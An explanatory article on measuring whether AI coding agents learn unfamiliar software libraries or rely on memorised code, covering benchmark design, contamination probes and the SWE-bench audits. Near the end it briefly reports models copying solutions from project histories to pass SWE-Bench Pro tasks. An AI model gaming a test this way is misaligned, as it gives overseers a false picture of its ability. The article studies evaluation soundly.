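# Measuring Whether AI Agents Learn Unfamiliar Software Libraries or Recall Familiar Ones

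## What a passing test can and cannot show

A software library is reusable code that other programs call. Programmers use libraries to read files, draw charts or handle tables of data without writing the code for these tasks again. A program calls a library through its API (application programming interface), the names, parameters and rules that the library's makers define. The names refer to abstractions, which are concepts such as "a group of rows" or "a ranking" that hide detail and that programmers can reuse in new combinations.

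AI agents now write a lot of the code that calls libraries. An agent is a language model that works in steps, reading files, running code and revising its work. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, files and limits. A test score measures the model and harness together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model, at the same reasoning effort, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% when the harness let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

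A model can know a library from training or learn it during a task. Training on enormous amounts of public code leaves traces of some of that code in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The agent has to learn anything newer or private during the task, from documentation, source files or error messages. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the weights. A library is novel if its names, behaviour or both are absent from the model's training data, as far as anyone can check.

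Testers usually score coding agents by pass rate, the share of tasks whose tests the submitted code passes. With one attempt per task, this is called pass@1. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *NovelAPIBench* that such totals reveal little about what knowledge a model lacked when it failed. Passes also reveal little about what a model knew, as a small invented library can illustrate.

### One task, four programs

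The library is called tally. It handles tables in Python, and this is all of its documentation:

```
for row in table      gives each row as a dictionary
pour(table, key)      groups the rows by their value in column key
.rank(column)         lists that column's values in each group, largest first
.at(n)                takes the value at position n; positions count from one
.settle()             does the work and returns a dictionary, one entry per group

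tally computes nothing until you call settle().

Example: the highest price in each category
    pour(items, "category").rank("price").at(1).settle()
```

The task is to write a function that returns the third-largest total in each region. The table `shops` has one row per shop, with a region and a total. In the test, the northern shops have totals of 90, 70, 40 and 10 and the southern ones 80, 60 and 50, so the right answer is 40 for the north and 50 for the south.

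One agent reads the page and follows it:

```python
def third(shops):
    return pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(3).settle()
```

Another takes the function names from the page and everything else from pandas, the most widely used table library in Python. Pandas counts positions from zero, so the third value sits at position 2, and it computes each step at once:

```python
def third(shops):
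    return pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(2)
```

This fails. The function returns an uncomputed plan where the test expects a dictionary.

An agent that can run its code may start from the same habits and get further:

```python
pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(2)            # error: plan not settled
pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(2).settle()   # north 70, south 60
pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(3).settle()   # north 40, south 50
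```

The error message led this agent to `settle()`. The agent then compared the output with the rows of the table, saw that the output contained the second-largest totals, and moved the position by one. It submitted exactly the same line as the agent that followed the page, so the two can be distinguished only by reading the log of steps.

The last agent ignores tally's functions altogether:

```python
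def third(shops):
    totals = {}
    for row in shops:
        totals.setdefault(row["region"], []).append(row["total"])
    return {r: sorted(t, reverse=True)[2] for r, t in totals.items()}
```

This passes too. A tester who looks only at results records three passes out of four, but each pass came about in a different way.

The agent that followed the page passed by in-context learning. The agent that corrected itself passed largely by transfer, which means applying knowledge of a familiar library to a similar new one. The agent with the loops passed by bypass, which means solving the task without the library's abstractions. Bypass is easy to overlook because it doesn't lower the test score. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents passed 86.4% of tests with no library, about as many as with one.

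An agent can pass a test by recall, which means producing code from what training stored in the model's weights. In the tally example, recall caused a failure. Using position 2 without `settle()` was wrong because tally differs from pandas on those points. If the task had called for pandas, the same habits would have produced a pass without the agent using the documentation. The agent could also have passed without the documentation if tally had been on the public web before the model's training cutoff, and public benchmarks do end up in training data.

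These explanations mix, even within one line of code. The agent that followed the page still relied on training for Python, for the idea of grouping and for the habit of chaining calls. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a similar mixture in a simpler setting, where models sorted texts into categories after seeing a few examples. The examples could help the model recognise a task it already knew from training, or teach it a pairing of inputs and labels it had never seen. Recognition gave a fair score even when the examples had no correct labels, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. The ability to learn new pairings appeared as models grew and kept improving as examples were added. Tally's page can help in both ways, since "groups the rows" points to an operation every coding model knows, while "positions count from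 one" gives the model new information.

In *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023) gave models written descriptions of a library for image tasks, then replaced its function names with random strings in case the models already knew it. On a task of tagging objects in pictures, GPT-4's score fell from 63.8 to 58.9 and GPT-3.5's from 42.2 to 24.0. GPT-3.5 had therefore relied on the names for a good part of its score, either because it had seen the library before or because the words hinted at what the functions did. Both models are long out of date, but the result still shows that two models can get respectable scores on the same library while relying on its function names to quite different degrees.

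### Criteria for having learned a library

Four conditions separate learning from the other routes to a pass. An agent has learned a library to the extent that:

1. its success depends on the material it receives about the library;
2. its code follows the library where the library departs from convention;
3. it copes with combinations that the material does not show;
4. it uses the library's abstractions.

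A tester can check whether an agent depends on the material by running the same tasks without it. The score without the material is the no-documentation baseline, and the documentation gain is the score with the material minus that baseline. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tally tasks with the page and 10 without it (presumably by writing plain loops), the gain is 70 percentage points. Liu and colleagues use a similar check to choose their tasks. For each model, they keep only the tasks that it fails in all three sampled attempts when it has no information about the API in question. A library is therefore novel only relative to a particular model, and the tasks have to be selected again for each new model.

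A large gain is still weak evidence by itself. No agent could guess the name `pour`, so every agent needs the page in order to call it, including one that takes the names from the page and guesses the rest from pandas. A test can detect that agent where the new library differs from pandas, because an agent following the documentation would write different code there. Errors that come from following a familiar library's conventions where the new one differs are called interference. The test data must be chosen so that these errors change the result. If the north's second and third shops both had totals of 70, a program with `.at(2).settle()` would return the right number for that region despite the error.

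The condition about new combinations guards against copying. The example task does poorly on it because its solution differs from the sample on tally's page only in its names and one digit. Thayer, Chasins and Ko (2020), in *A Theory of Robust API Knowledge*, note that human developers can also paste in an example that fits their need without understanding it, and run into trouble once they have to adapt it. Thayer and colleagues call such knowledge brittle. Robust knowledge, in their account, has three components: the concepts that the API models, facts about what its calls do when they run, and patterns of use together with the reasons for them.

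One of their illustrations, from a web browser's drawing API, is much like `settle()`. Calling `rect()` only specifies a path, and nothing appears on the page until the program calls `stroke()` or `fill()`. A developer can copy the snippet, including the `stroke()` line, without knowing why that line is there. One who does know can swap in `fill()`, or leave out a shape and still get the rest drawn. A comparable task for tally would be to find the gap between the largest and the third-largest total in each region. The agent has to rank the groups once, take two positions from them and settle both before subtracting. No example on the page does that, but the page contains all the information the agent needs to do it.

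The tests don't detect whether the agent's code uses the abstractions, so this has to be measured separately. One measure is the reuse rate, which is the share of the functions in a good solution that the agent's code also calls. The program that follows the page calls all four of `pour`, `rank`, `at` and `settle`, and the program with loops calls none. Liu and colleagues count a solution as passing only if it actually calls the target API, and Patel and colleagues reported correctness and use of the supplied functions separately.

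### Does transfer count as learning?

The agent that started from pandas and corrected itself is the disputed case. On a strict view, it had learned little about tally, because it brought a ready-made solution and corrected it using the error message and the table. Its pass is also weak evidence of how it would do with a library that doesn't resemble a well-known one.

Under the strict view, human experts would fail too. A programmer who knows one table library draws on that knowledge when learning the next. Thayer and colleagues describe developers filling gaps this way, for instance by guessing what a function does from a familiar term in its name. Most new libraries resemble older ones, so an agent that could not use analogy would lack a large part of ordinary competence.

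François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, offered a way to treat the question as one of degree. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, adjusted for how much the new tasks differ from what it has already met. A system may use prior knowledge, but the measure accounts for it. Suppose two agents pass the same tally tasks after the same number of runs, but the first had trained on a hundred table libraries and the second had seen none. Their pass rates are equal, but the second acquired more skill.

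The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though it grants that efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark that defines intelligence this way may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Neither objection matters much for testing whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar library. That is a narrower question than whether the agent is intelligent, and efficiency is close to what the tester wants to know.

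Applying the proposal to libraries is harder. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by counting the actions a player needs to solve a game on first contact, and compares the count with that of human players. The designers tried to remove the influence of prior knowledge, so the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic elements such as objects and simple geometry. They also argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to what a model knows about a domain. At the time, the best AI systems scored below 1%. Later that year, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, though it stopped short of calling this general intelligence. The result makes it hard to maintain that models can only replay their training.

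But a Python library cannot be stripped in this way. An agent's knowledge of pandas from training helps it with tally's `pour` but misleads it at `.at(3)`. Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so they can't measure its prior knowledge directly and have to use the no-documentation baseline as a proxy. Experience is easier to measure, by counting the runs, errors and pages read before the first correct program. The agent that followed the page needed one run, and the agent that corrected itself needed three.

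"Transfer" can also refer to either skill in using supplied information or knowledge of another library. Liu and colleagues trained models further on some APIs and tested them on others. The training helped little unless the models also received information about the unseen API. This suggests that the models mostly carried over skill in applying such information, which is hardly an alternative to learning. Knowledge of how pandas counts positions is different because it can be wrong for the library being tested.

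Transfer should count as learning when the agent drops the old convention wherever the new library departs from it, and continues to do so. If the agent that corrected itself uses `.at(2)` again at the start of its next tally task in the same session, it has fixed one program but has not retained the correction.

All of this matters most for private code. A company's internal library is normally absent from the training data, and the people deciding whether to let an agent work with it have only scores from elsewhere. Scores that rest on recall are almost no help in predicting how the agent will do there. Scores that rest on transfer are useful to the extent that the internal library resembles a public one, but small differences can cause errors that are hard to notice. A forgotten `settle()` stops the program at once, but `.at(2).settle()` returns a dictionary of second-largest totals that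 nobody may question for months. Bypass can pass the tests and still cause a different problem later. If the company changes tally to leave out closed shops, every program that calls it picks up the change, but the hand-written loops still count those shops.

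## Ways to obtain a library the model has not seen

A company can test an agent on its own internal library. Other testers have to find or make a library that is absent or rare in the model's training data. They can pick one released after the training cutoff, get access to private code, rename the identifiers in a well-known library, invent a library, or choose an obscure public one. These sources differ in how realistic they are, how long they stay new, and what is new about them. Testers need to know what is new to interpret a score.

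### Four levels of novelty

A library can have new names, signatures, behaviour or concepts. A function's signature specifies which parameters it takes, in what order, and which have default values.

Compared with pandas, tally is new at three of these levels. `pour` is a new name for what pandas calls `groupby`. The signature is new because `pour` takes the table as its first argument, while `groupby` is a method of the table in pandas. The behaviour is new because tally counts positions from one and computes nothing until the program calls `settle()`. Tally has no new concepts, since groups and rankings are common in table libraries and several existing libraries also delay computation until the program asks for a result.

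To include a new concept, tally would need a feature with no ready counterpart in other table libraries. Suppose a row could belong partly to several groups, so that a shop near the border counted 70% towards the north and 30% towards the south, and every later operation had to account for these shares. An agent could not work out from pandas what `.at(3)` means here, because it is unclear which shop is third when shops count as fractions. Even this idea has precedents, since mathematicians have long studied sets with partial membership. A concept is therefore new only to a degree, and is usually an unfamiliar combination of older ideas.

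### Libraries released after the cutoff

The most natural source is a real library released after the model's training data ended. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used TorchData, a library for building data pipelines that came out in May 2022. All the models tested had trained on code from before that date. The benchmark, TorchDataEval, has 50 handwritten tasks, about 90% of which need only one or two of the library's functions. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, passed 8.1% of the 50 tasks without documentation and 44.8% with the right documentation and examples. A harder set of tasks, adapted from real projects, often needed more than ten functions per task. On that set, the same help raised Codex's pass rate from 6.1% to 15.8%.

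A library like this has the quirks and documentation gaps of real software. But because the people who write new libraries know the old ones, much of the novelty tends to be at the lower levels. TorchData's developers describe its central concept, the DataPipe, as a renaming and repurposing of the older `Dataset` from PyTorch, the machine-learning library that TorchData accompanies.

Good candidates are also rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ExploraCoder* that a library new enough to be unknown seldom has many programs that use it, and testers need such programs to base realistic tasks on. This is one reason several research groups returned to TorchData, even as it stopped being new.

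Wang and colleagues treated TorchData as unseen by a version of GPT-4 trained on data up to September 2021, and as known to a later version trained on data up to April 2023. When asked to name five functions from the library, the earlier version made up plausible names such as `torchdata.datasets.ImageFolder`. The later version gave real names with correct import paths, so TorchData had stopped being an unseen library within eleven months of its release.

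But the later version's advantage was small. Without documentation, it passed 7.4% of tasks from real projects, against 3.5% for the earlier version. Wang and colleagues also wrote 100 harder tasks, each combining 8 to 14 functions, and the later version's pass rate on these was only 0.16%. When both versions could consult the documentation and try out calls step by step, the earlier one passed 16.5% and the later one 14.6%. Seeing the library in training evidently did not enable the model to combine its functions.

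Testers can replace expired material automatically. In NovelAPIBench, Liu and colleagues install the last release of a library before a chosen date and a more recent release, list the public functions of both, and keep those that are new or have a changed signature. Their software then gathers each function's documentation, generates tasks, and checks that a reference solution runs. When a new model can already do most of the tasks, the tester repeats the process with a later date.

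New releases of popular libraries contain many functions that a model may not have seen. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tracked three popular Python libraries through 29 releases and found that between 33% and 71% of each library's functions had been added, changed or removed. Models did worst on the functions of the latest releases, though newer models partly closed that gap. Nearness to the training cutoff did not explain the decline. A possible reason is that programmers take years to write much code with a new function, so a model's training data may contain few examples of it even when the function predates the cutoff.

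Comparing signatures misses changes in behavior that leave the signature the same. If the next release of tally switched to counting positions from zero, the signature of `.at(n)` would not change, but existing programs would return the wrong shop. The method also finds few new concepts, because a function added to an old library usually works with the concepts it already has.

### Private code

Internal company code is the most realistic source for testing how an agent will do inside a company, but outsiders can seldom use it. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) notes that such libraries are usually closed-source and often tied to a company's own systems, and its experiments use public libraries as stand-ins. Even if a researcher gets access, nobody else can repeat the test while the library stays secret, and later models may train on it once it becomes public.

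A company testing for its own purposes avoids the dilemma, but its private code may not be new to the model. Companies often wrap public libraries in their own functions, and an agent that recognises the public library underneath has little left to learn. Zan and colleagues, for example, open with an internal library that repackages a pandas function under another name.

Testers can also commission private material. For *CL-bench* (2026), a general test of learning from context, domain experts wrote texts containing knowledge that is absent from the public internet or comes from obscure fields. Without the texts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of the tasks. This approach produces material the model has not seen, but experts cost money, and for a library they would have to write working code as well as a description.

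### Existing libraries with new names

Renaming parts of an existing library takes much less work. Zan and colleagues took 101 existing tasks for pandas and 101 for NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, and replaced the keywords. Pandas became `monkey`, its `DataFrame` became `KnowledgeFrame` and `groupby` became `grouper`. They also reworded the documentation. They called the resulting benchmarks, MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval, "pseudo-private".

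Without documentation, Codex passed 54% of the original pandas tasks but only 3.4% of the disguised ones. On NumPy, its score fell from 62% to 20.2%. Since only the words had changed, these drops show that Codex relied heavily on recalling names. The right documentation and examples raised its score on MonkeyEval, the disguised pandas tasks, to 19.2%. This was still far below its 54% on the original tasks, so Codex was also poor at using a new vocabulary for a library it knew well. These scores are of historical interest only, because current models are far better at following documentation.

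The same trick applied to our running example shows what renaming leaves in place. Here is the task from the previous section in real pandas, followed by a disguised version:

```python
shops.groupby("region")["total"].apply(lambda t: t.nlargest(3).iloc[2])
shops.pour("region")["total"].employ(lambda t: t.rank(3).at[2])
```

The second line is a word-for-word translation. The calls come in the same order, positions still start at zero, and the program still runs each step immediately, so an agent needs only a glossary of the new names to write it. The agent that failed on tally by following pandas would pass here. Renaming prevents recall by name, but the agent can still rely on everything it knows about the familiar library's structure.

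Renaming doesn't always remove the original names completely. In BeatNumEval, `mean` became `average` and `cumsum` became `cumulative_sum`, which a model could guess. The random strings that Patel and colleagues used give no such hints. Some BeatNumEval tasks also need no library function. The expression `x[:,None]+y*8` solves one of them and contains nothing to rename. This may account for part of the 20.2% that Codex scored without documentation.

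The disguise is harder to maintain with agents, because they run code and read the output, and a single error message that mentions pandas reveals the real library. Wang and colleagues therefore built software that turns the invented names into real ones before running the model's code, then turns the real names in outputs and error messages back into invented ones. They also deleted phrases that revealed the real library, such as "using np.linspace", from the task descriptions. The disguise would have to be more thorough still for an agent that can open the library's source files, and a strong model might recognise pandas from its structure anyway.

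A renamed library can also become familiar to newer models. Zan and colleagues published their full list of substitutions, so a model trained since then may have read it, but a tester can easily draw up a new one. Renaming remains useful as a control because only the names change, so the difference between a model's scores on the original and renamed versions measures how much it depends on the original names.

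### Libraries and updates invented for the test

A tester who invents the library can choose what is new about it. The smallest such invention is a change to one existing function. For *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 161 of these changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages, along with 670 tasks that require them. One change adds a `reverse` option to NumPy's `argsort` so that it can sort in descending order.

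GPT-4 first described the update and why someone might want it, and wrote the new function signature and documentation. It then wrote ten tests and a working version of the function, usually by wrapping the old one. The researchers accepted a version if it passed at least 70% of the tests and did better on them than the original function. Only about 41% of the proposed updates met these criteria. The researchers then read the accepted updates and removed roughly half as duplicates or trivial changes.

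Under their scoring rule, a program counts only if it passes with the new function installed and fails with the old one, which excludes solutions that ignore the update. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.9% by this rule without the documentation and 58.7% with it. By ordinary pass rate it scored 51.8% without the documentation, so about half of the tasks could be solved without the update. A single new option is rarely necessary, because programmers already had ways to do without it, such as sorting in ascending order and reversing the result.

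Liu, Pandit and colleagues chose invented updates because real ones would probably enter the training data of the next generation of models. They concede that this makes the benchmark less realistic, and report that it was very difficult to invent updates that were both creative and plausible. Invented updates can also enter training data once they are published. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), for example, uses the 2024 tasks to test a Qwen 3 model that is newer than the benchmark and could have been trained on it.

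Invented updates vary in how much they require a model to learn. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) includes pure renames, such as replacing Python's `tuple(iterable)` with `create_tuple(iterable)`. The `reverse` option changes a function's signature and adds a little behaviour. Neither requires the model to learn a new concept, and a change to one function hardly could, because the rest of the library stays the same.

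*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) describes SynthAPI, in which a language model writes small but complete applications from scratch. For each application, the model defines the types of data, a database layout and a set of public functions that work on the database. A later stage builds tasks from those functions. The functions depend on one another, as they do in a real library, so an agent has to combine them. SynthAPI is designed for agents that call functions as tools, but a similar process could produce libraries for programs to import. A tester could generate a new library for every round of testing and never publish it.

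The drawback is that a language model tends to write conventional libraries. An invented booking system will probably have a function for making a booking, with parameters in the usual order, and the tested model may guess correctly without reading anything. To avoid this, somebody has to choose unusual rules, such as that positions start at one or that groups overlap by degree, and make the whole library consistent with them. The one comparison in *CodeUpdateArena* offers some reassurance that models don't have an advantage on material from their own family, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4 on the tasks that GPT-4 had written.

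### Languages and libraries that are public but scarce

Models may have learned little from material that is scarce on the public web. Most of the evidence concerns programming languages, which raise the same problem as libraries on a larger scale.

For *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MoonBit, a young language that they describe as largely absent from training data. Agents had to build 22 complete systems in it, including a zip file reader and a C parser, from written specifications. The function signatures were fixed, and hidden tests determined whether each system passed. Each system required 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, or weeks to months of work for an experienced developer. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 systems and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Both models have since had stronger successors.

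This is good evidence that agents can do long pieces of work in a language they have seen little of, but weaker evidence that they can learn new abstractions. Programmers have written zip readers and C parsers many times in other languages, and MoonBit's main ideas, such as pattern matching, are common in older languages. An agent could therefore recall the design from training and learn only how to express it in MoonBit. Zhang and colleagues picked systems that hardly exist in MoonBit, which rules out copying a finished MoonBit program but not this kind of translation. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tests agents on Cangjie, another young language, and aims to separate learning the language from solving hard algorithmic problems, so that failures are easier to interpret.

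A tester can also mistake a library that is rare in the training data for one that is absent from it. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests on FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of the 100 tasks in one set, which depended on idioms peculiar to FORM. GLM-5.2 completed 40.6% of the 32 tasks in another set, also without documentation. Those tasks were self-contained and closer to general symbolic programming. GLM-5.2 must have learned some FORM in training, but this showed only on the easier tasks. A tester who ran only the first set would conclude that none of the models knew FORM.

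A model may also know a language's older features better than its newer ones. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) counts MoonBit among the languages with almost no public code, but acknowledges that recent models may have seen some of it. They are less likely to know its newest features, such as the "virtual packages" added in May 2025. A tester who relies on a language having little public code should therefore choose which of its features to test, as well as the language itself.

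This source offers real, varied material with working tools. *DSL-Bench* (2026) covers 18 languages built for particular fields, each with a syntax checker and tests of what the programs do. However, it selects languages to represent a range of fields, so a tester who wants unfamiliar ones would still have to check whether each model already knows each language.

### Which sources test abstraction

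The table shows which levels of novelty a tester can expect from each source. The entries are judgements about typical cases, so a particular library may differ.

| Source | New names | New signatures | New behaviour | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library released after the cutoff | yes | yes | often | rarely |
| Changes between two releases | yes | yes | missed if the signature stays the same | rarely |
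| Private code | yes | yes | often | in specialised fields |
| Renamed library | yes | no | no | no |
| Invented update | sometimes | often | in one function | no |
| Invented library | yes | yes | if the designer adds it | if the designer adds it |
| Scarce language or library | yes | yes | often | sometimes |

Changing the names and signatures in a familiar table library mainly tests whether an agent reads the documentation. That is a useful skill, but the agent can look up each call separately and still rely on what it learned from the familiar library about how table libraries work.

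New behaviour tests abstraction only when it affects how calls fit together. In tally, counting from one affects only `.at`, so an agent can handle it by adding one to the intended number. The library also delays computation until `settle()` is called, which affects how calls combine. If a task asks for the difference between two totals, an agent that overlooks the delay will try to subtract one uncomputed plan from another.

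New concepts test learning most directly because the agent has no older abstraction to reuse. In the version of tally with overlapping groups, the agent would have to work out what ranking means for fractional shops and apply that meaning to questions the documentation does not answer. Only an invented library lets a tester include such a concept on purpose. However, an agent may fail either because the concept is unfamiliar or because it is hard. Testing the same concept on a model already trained on examples of it would help distinguish these causes.

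A company choosing an agent may care more about the lower levels. Most internal libraries handle familiar things, such as tables, users and payments, with local names and rules. For that work, a test with new signatures and a few departures from convention is probably a better guide than one built around an entirely new concept.

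## Checking what the model already knows

A release date is the easiest evidence that a library is new to a model, but it proves little. Suppose tally appeared on the public web in April 2025 and a tester wants to use it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of specifications that also covers older models, gives February 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge, which would make tally new to the model. But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data, which may therefore include tally's documentation. The model presumably has patchy knowledge of the five months between those dates.

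Developers also replace their models quickly. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026 with training data up to January, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5.1 followed twelve weeks later with data up to June. A library released in March 2026 was therefore new to Fable 5 but may have been in Fable 5.1's training data.

A model's knowledge can also be older than its cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (2024) compared models' stated cutoffs with the dates of the Wikipedia page versions they had learned best. The dates matched closely for only one family of models. Web crawls contain many old copies of the same page, and the software that removes duplicates from training data misses copies that differ slightly. For the same reason, a model may have learned an old release of a library much better than a newer one, even if both came out before the cutoff.

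A library's release date also doesn't rule out that the model has seen an equivalent library. If an older table library also counted positions from one and delayed its computation, a model could have learned tally's peculiarities without ever seeing tally. Testers therefore have to examine the model itself or, where they can, its training data.

### Running the tasks without documentation

The no-documentation baseline is the easiest check, and anyone who can run the model can do it. But withholding everything about the library takes some care with agents, because an agent with a terminal can call Python's `help()` on an installed package or open its source files, and an agent with web access can look the library up. A project's history may also contain the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial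 Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Such copying inflates a baseline just as recall from training does.

The tester should also read the agent's code. If the agent passes the tally task with hand-written loops, this shows only that the task doesn't require tally. If it writes `pour(shops, "region")` and finishes with `.settle()` without seeing the page, it almost certainly knows the library.

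The baseline can miss partial knowledge. The later of the two GPT-4 versions in the previous section could name real TorchData functions, yet it solved few tasks without documentation. A tester who saw only the pass rate might have concluded that TorchData was new to the model. Partial knowledge can still matter when the agent is given documentation, because it leaves the agent with less to learn.

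### The selection effect

A tester can discard every task that the model solves without documentation. NovelAPIBench, for example, keeps the tasks that a model fails three times. The baseline on the remaining tasks is usually still above zero, because a model can fail three times by bad luck.

Suppose there are 100 tasks. The model has no chance of solving 50 of them without documentation, and a 30% chance of solving each of the other 50 on any attempt. Its true baseline is 15%. The tester keeps a task after three failures:

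```
impossible tasks kept      50 × 1             = 50
possible tasks kept        50 × 0.7³          = 17.15
all tasks kept             50 + 17.15         = 67.15

expected passes on retest  17.15 × 0.3        = 5.145
expected pass rate         5.145 / 67.15      = 7.7%
```

The model passes about 7.7% of the kept tasks on a retest without any new information. A tester who gave it a useless page of documentation and assumed a baseline of zero would wrongly conclude that the page had helped.

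For tasks with success probabilities *p* and a filter of *k* failures, the general formula for the retest rate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* divided by the sum of (1 − *p*)^*k*. This rate is above zero whenever at least one task has *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Requiring ten failures instead of three lowers the rate in this example to 0.8%, but it requires many more runs.

The remedy is to measure the baseline again on the kept tasks, without counting the filtering attempts. If the agent then passes 40% with documentation and 7.7% without, the gain is about 32 percentage points instead of 40. This gain applies only to the kept tasks, which are harder on average than the original hundred.

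### Asking for hidden details

A tester can also question the model about the library, for example by asking which call starts the computation in tally. A model guessing from similar Python libraries would probably answer `collect()` or `compute()`, so the correct answer, `settle()`, would be strong evidence that it has seen tally. Asking whether positions start at zero or one is much less useful, since a guess is right half the time.

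Most published probes of this kind concern SWE-bench, a test of whether agents can repair real software. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 public Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and hidden tests check its changes. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened. The projects are well known, such as Django, a framework for building websites, so the tasks don't test whether an agent can learn a new library. But the same probing methods can reveal what a model knows about any code.

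Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the project's name and the issue text, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from other popular Python projects, such as pandas and NumPy, no model did better than 53%. The gap remained when the researchers removed issues that mentioned file paths.

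The 76% would be hard to interpret without the comparison with other projects. An experienced Django developer could also guess where the code for checking usernames is from knowledge of the project, without knowing the solution to any task. But even that familiarity would be a problem in a test of learning a new library.

In another probe, Liang's team deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word) in the output that also occurred in the real repair. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

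In a third probe, Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. Depending on the model, at least one continuation exactly matched the real repair in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. This result is harder to interpret because some changes may be a single obvious line that a model could guess without recalling it, and because they ran the probe only on SWE-bench Verified, so there are no results from other benchmarks to compare.

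In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models each issue in stages, from general to specific. After each stage, human experts checked whether the model had produced details of the repair that were not in the prompt. Every model tested showed evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% it recalled lines of the repair or details of the tests. The second figure is stronger evidence of recall, because the first includes names of files and functions, which a model can sometimes infer from the issue.

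These probes need no access to training data, but a negative result is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a text. The model may decline to recite code, or may have learned from the text without being able to reproduce it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the best-known audit of this kind. The audit began after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

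OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the set. GPT-5 could see each task's identifier, description, tests and original fix, and had 15 turns to vary its approach. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. Where contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

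All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini returned details of the description and the repair, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude named the file and method of another repair and quoted a code comment word for word.

The GPT-5.2 example is less clear-cut evidence of recall than it looks. The model reproduced the exact lines that stop Django from querying its database when the username is missing, but GPT-5 had already told it that this was the purpose of the repair. A competent programmer could have guessed most of the code from that hint. The model also included a check for a missing password, which is stronger evidence of recall because the hint did not mention it. OpenAI published such examples without saying what share of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce.

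The audit also examined the tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description didn't specify, and another 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 had trouble with. They found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among those they didn't review.

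Flawed tests make contamination worse. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails, while one that remembers the original fix passes. A test of a new library could have the same problem if its hidden tests depended on names or rules missing from the documentation.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its probes had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro and no model had reproduced a complete repair. It has since withdrawn that recommendation, citing broken tasks rather than new evidence of memorisation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated review with a final human judgement had identified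 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers had identified 249. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish the results of such audits. These would include checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on the tasks that look clean.

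### Comparing older and newer material

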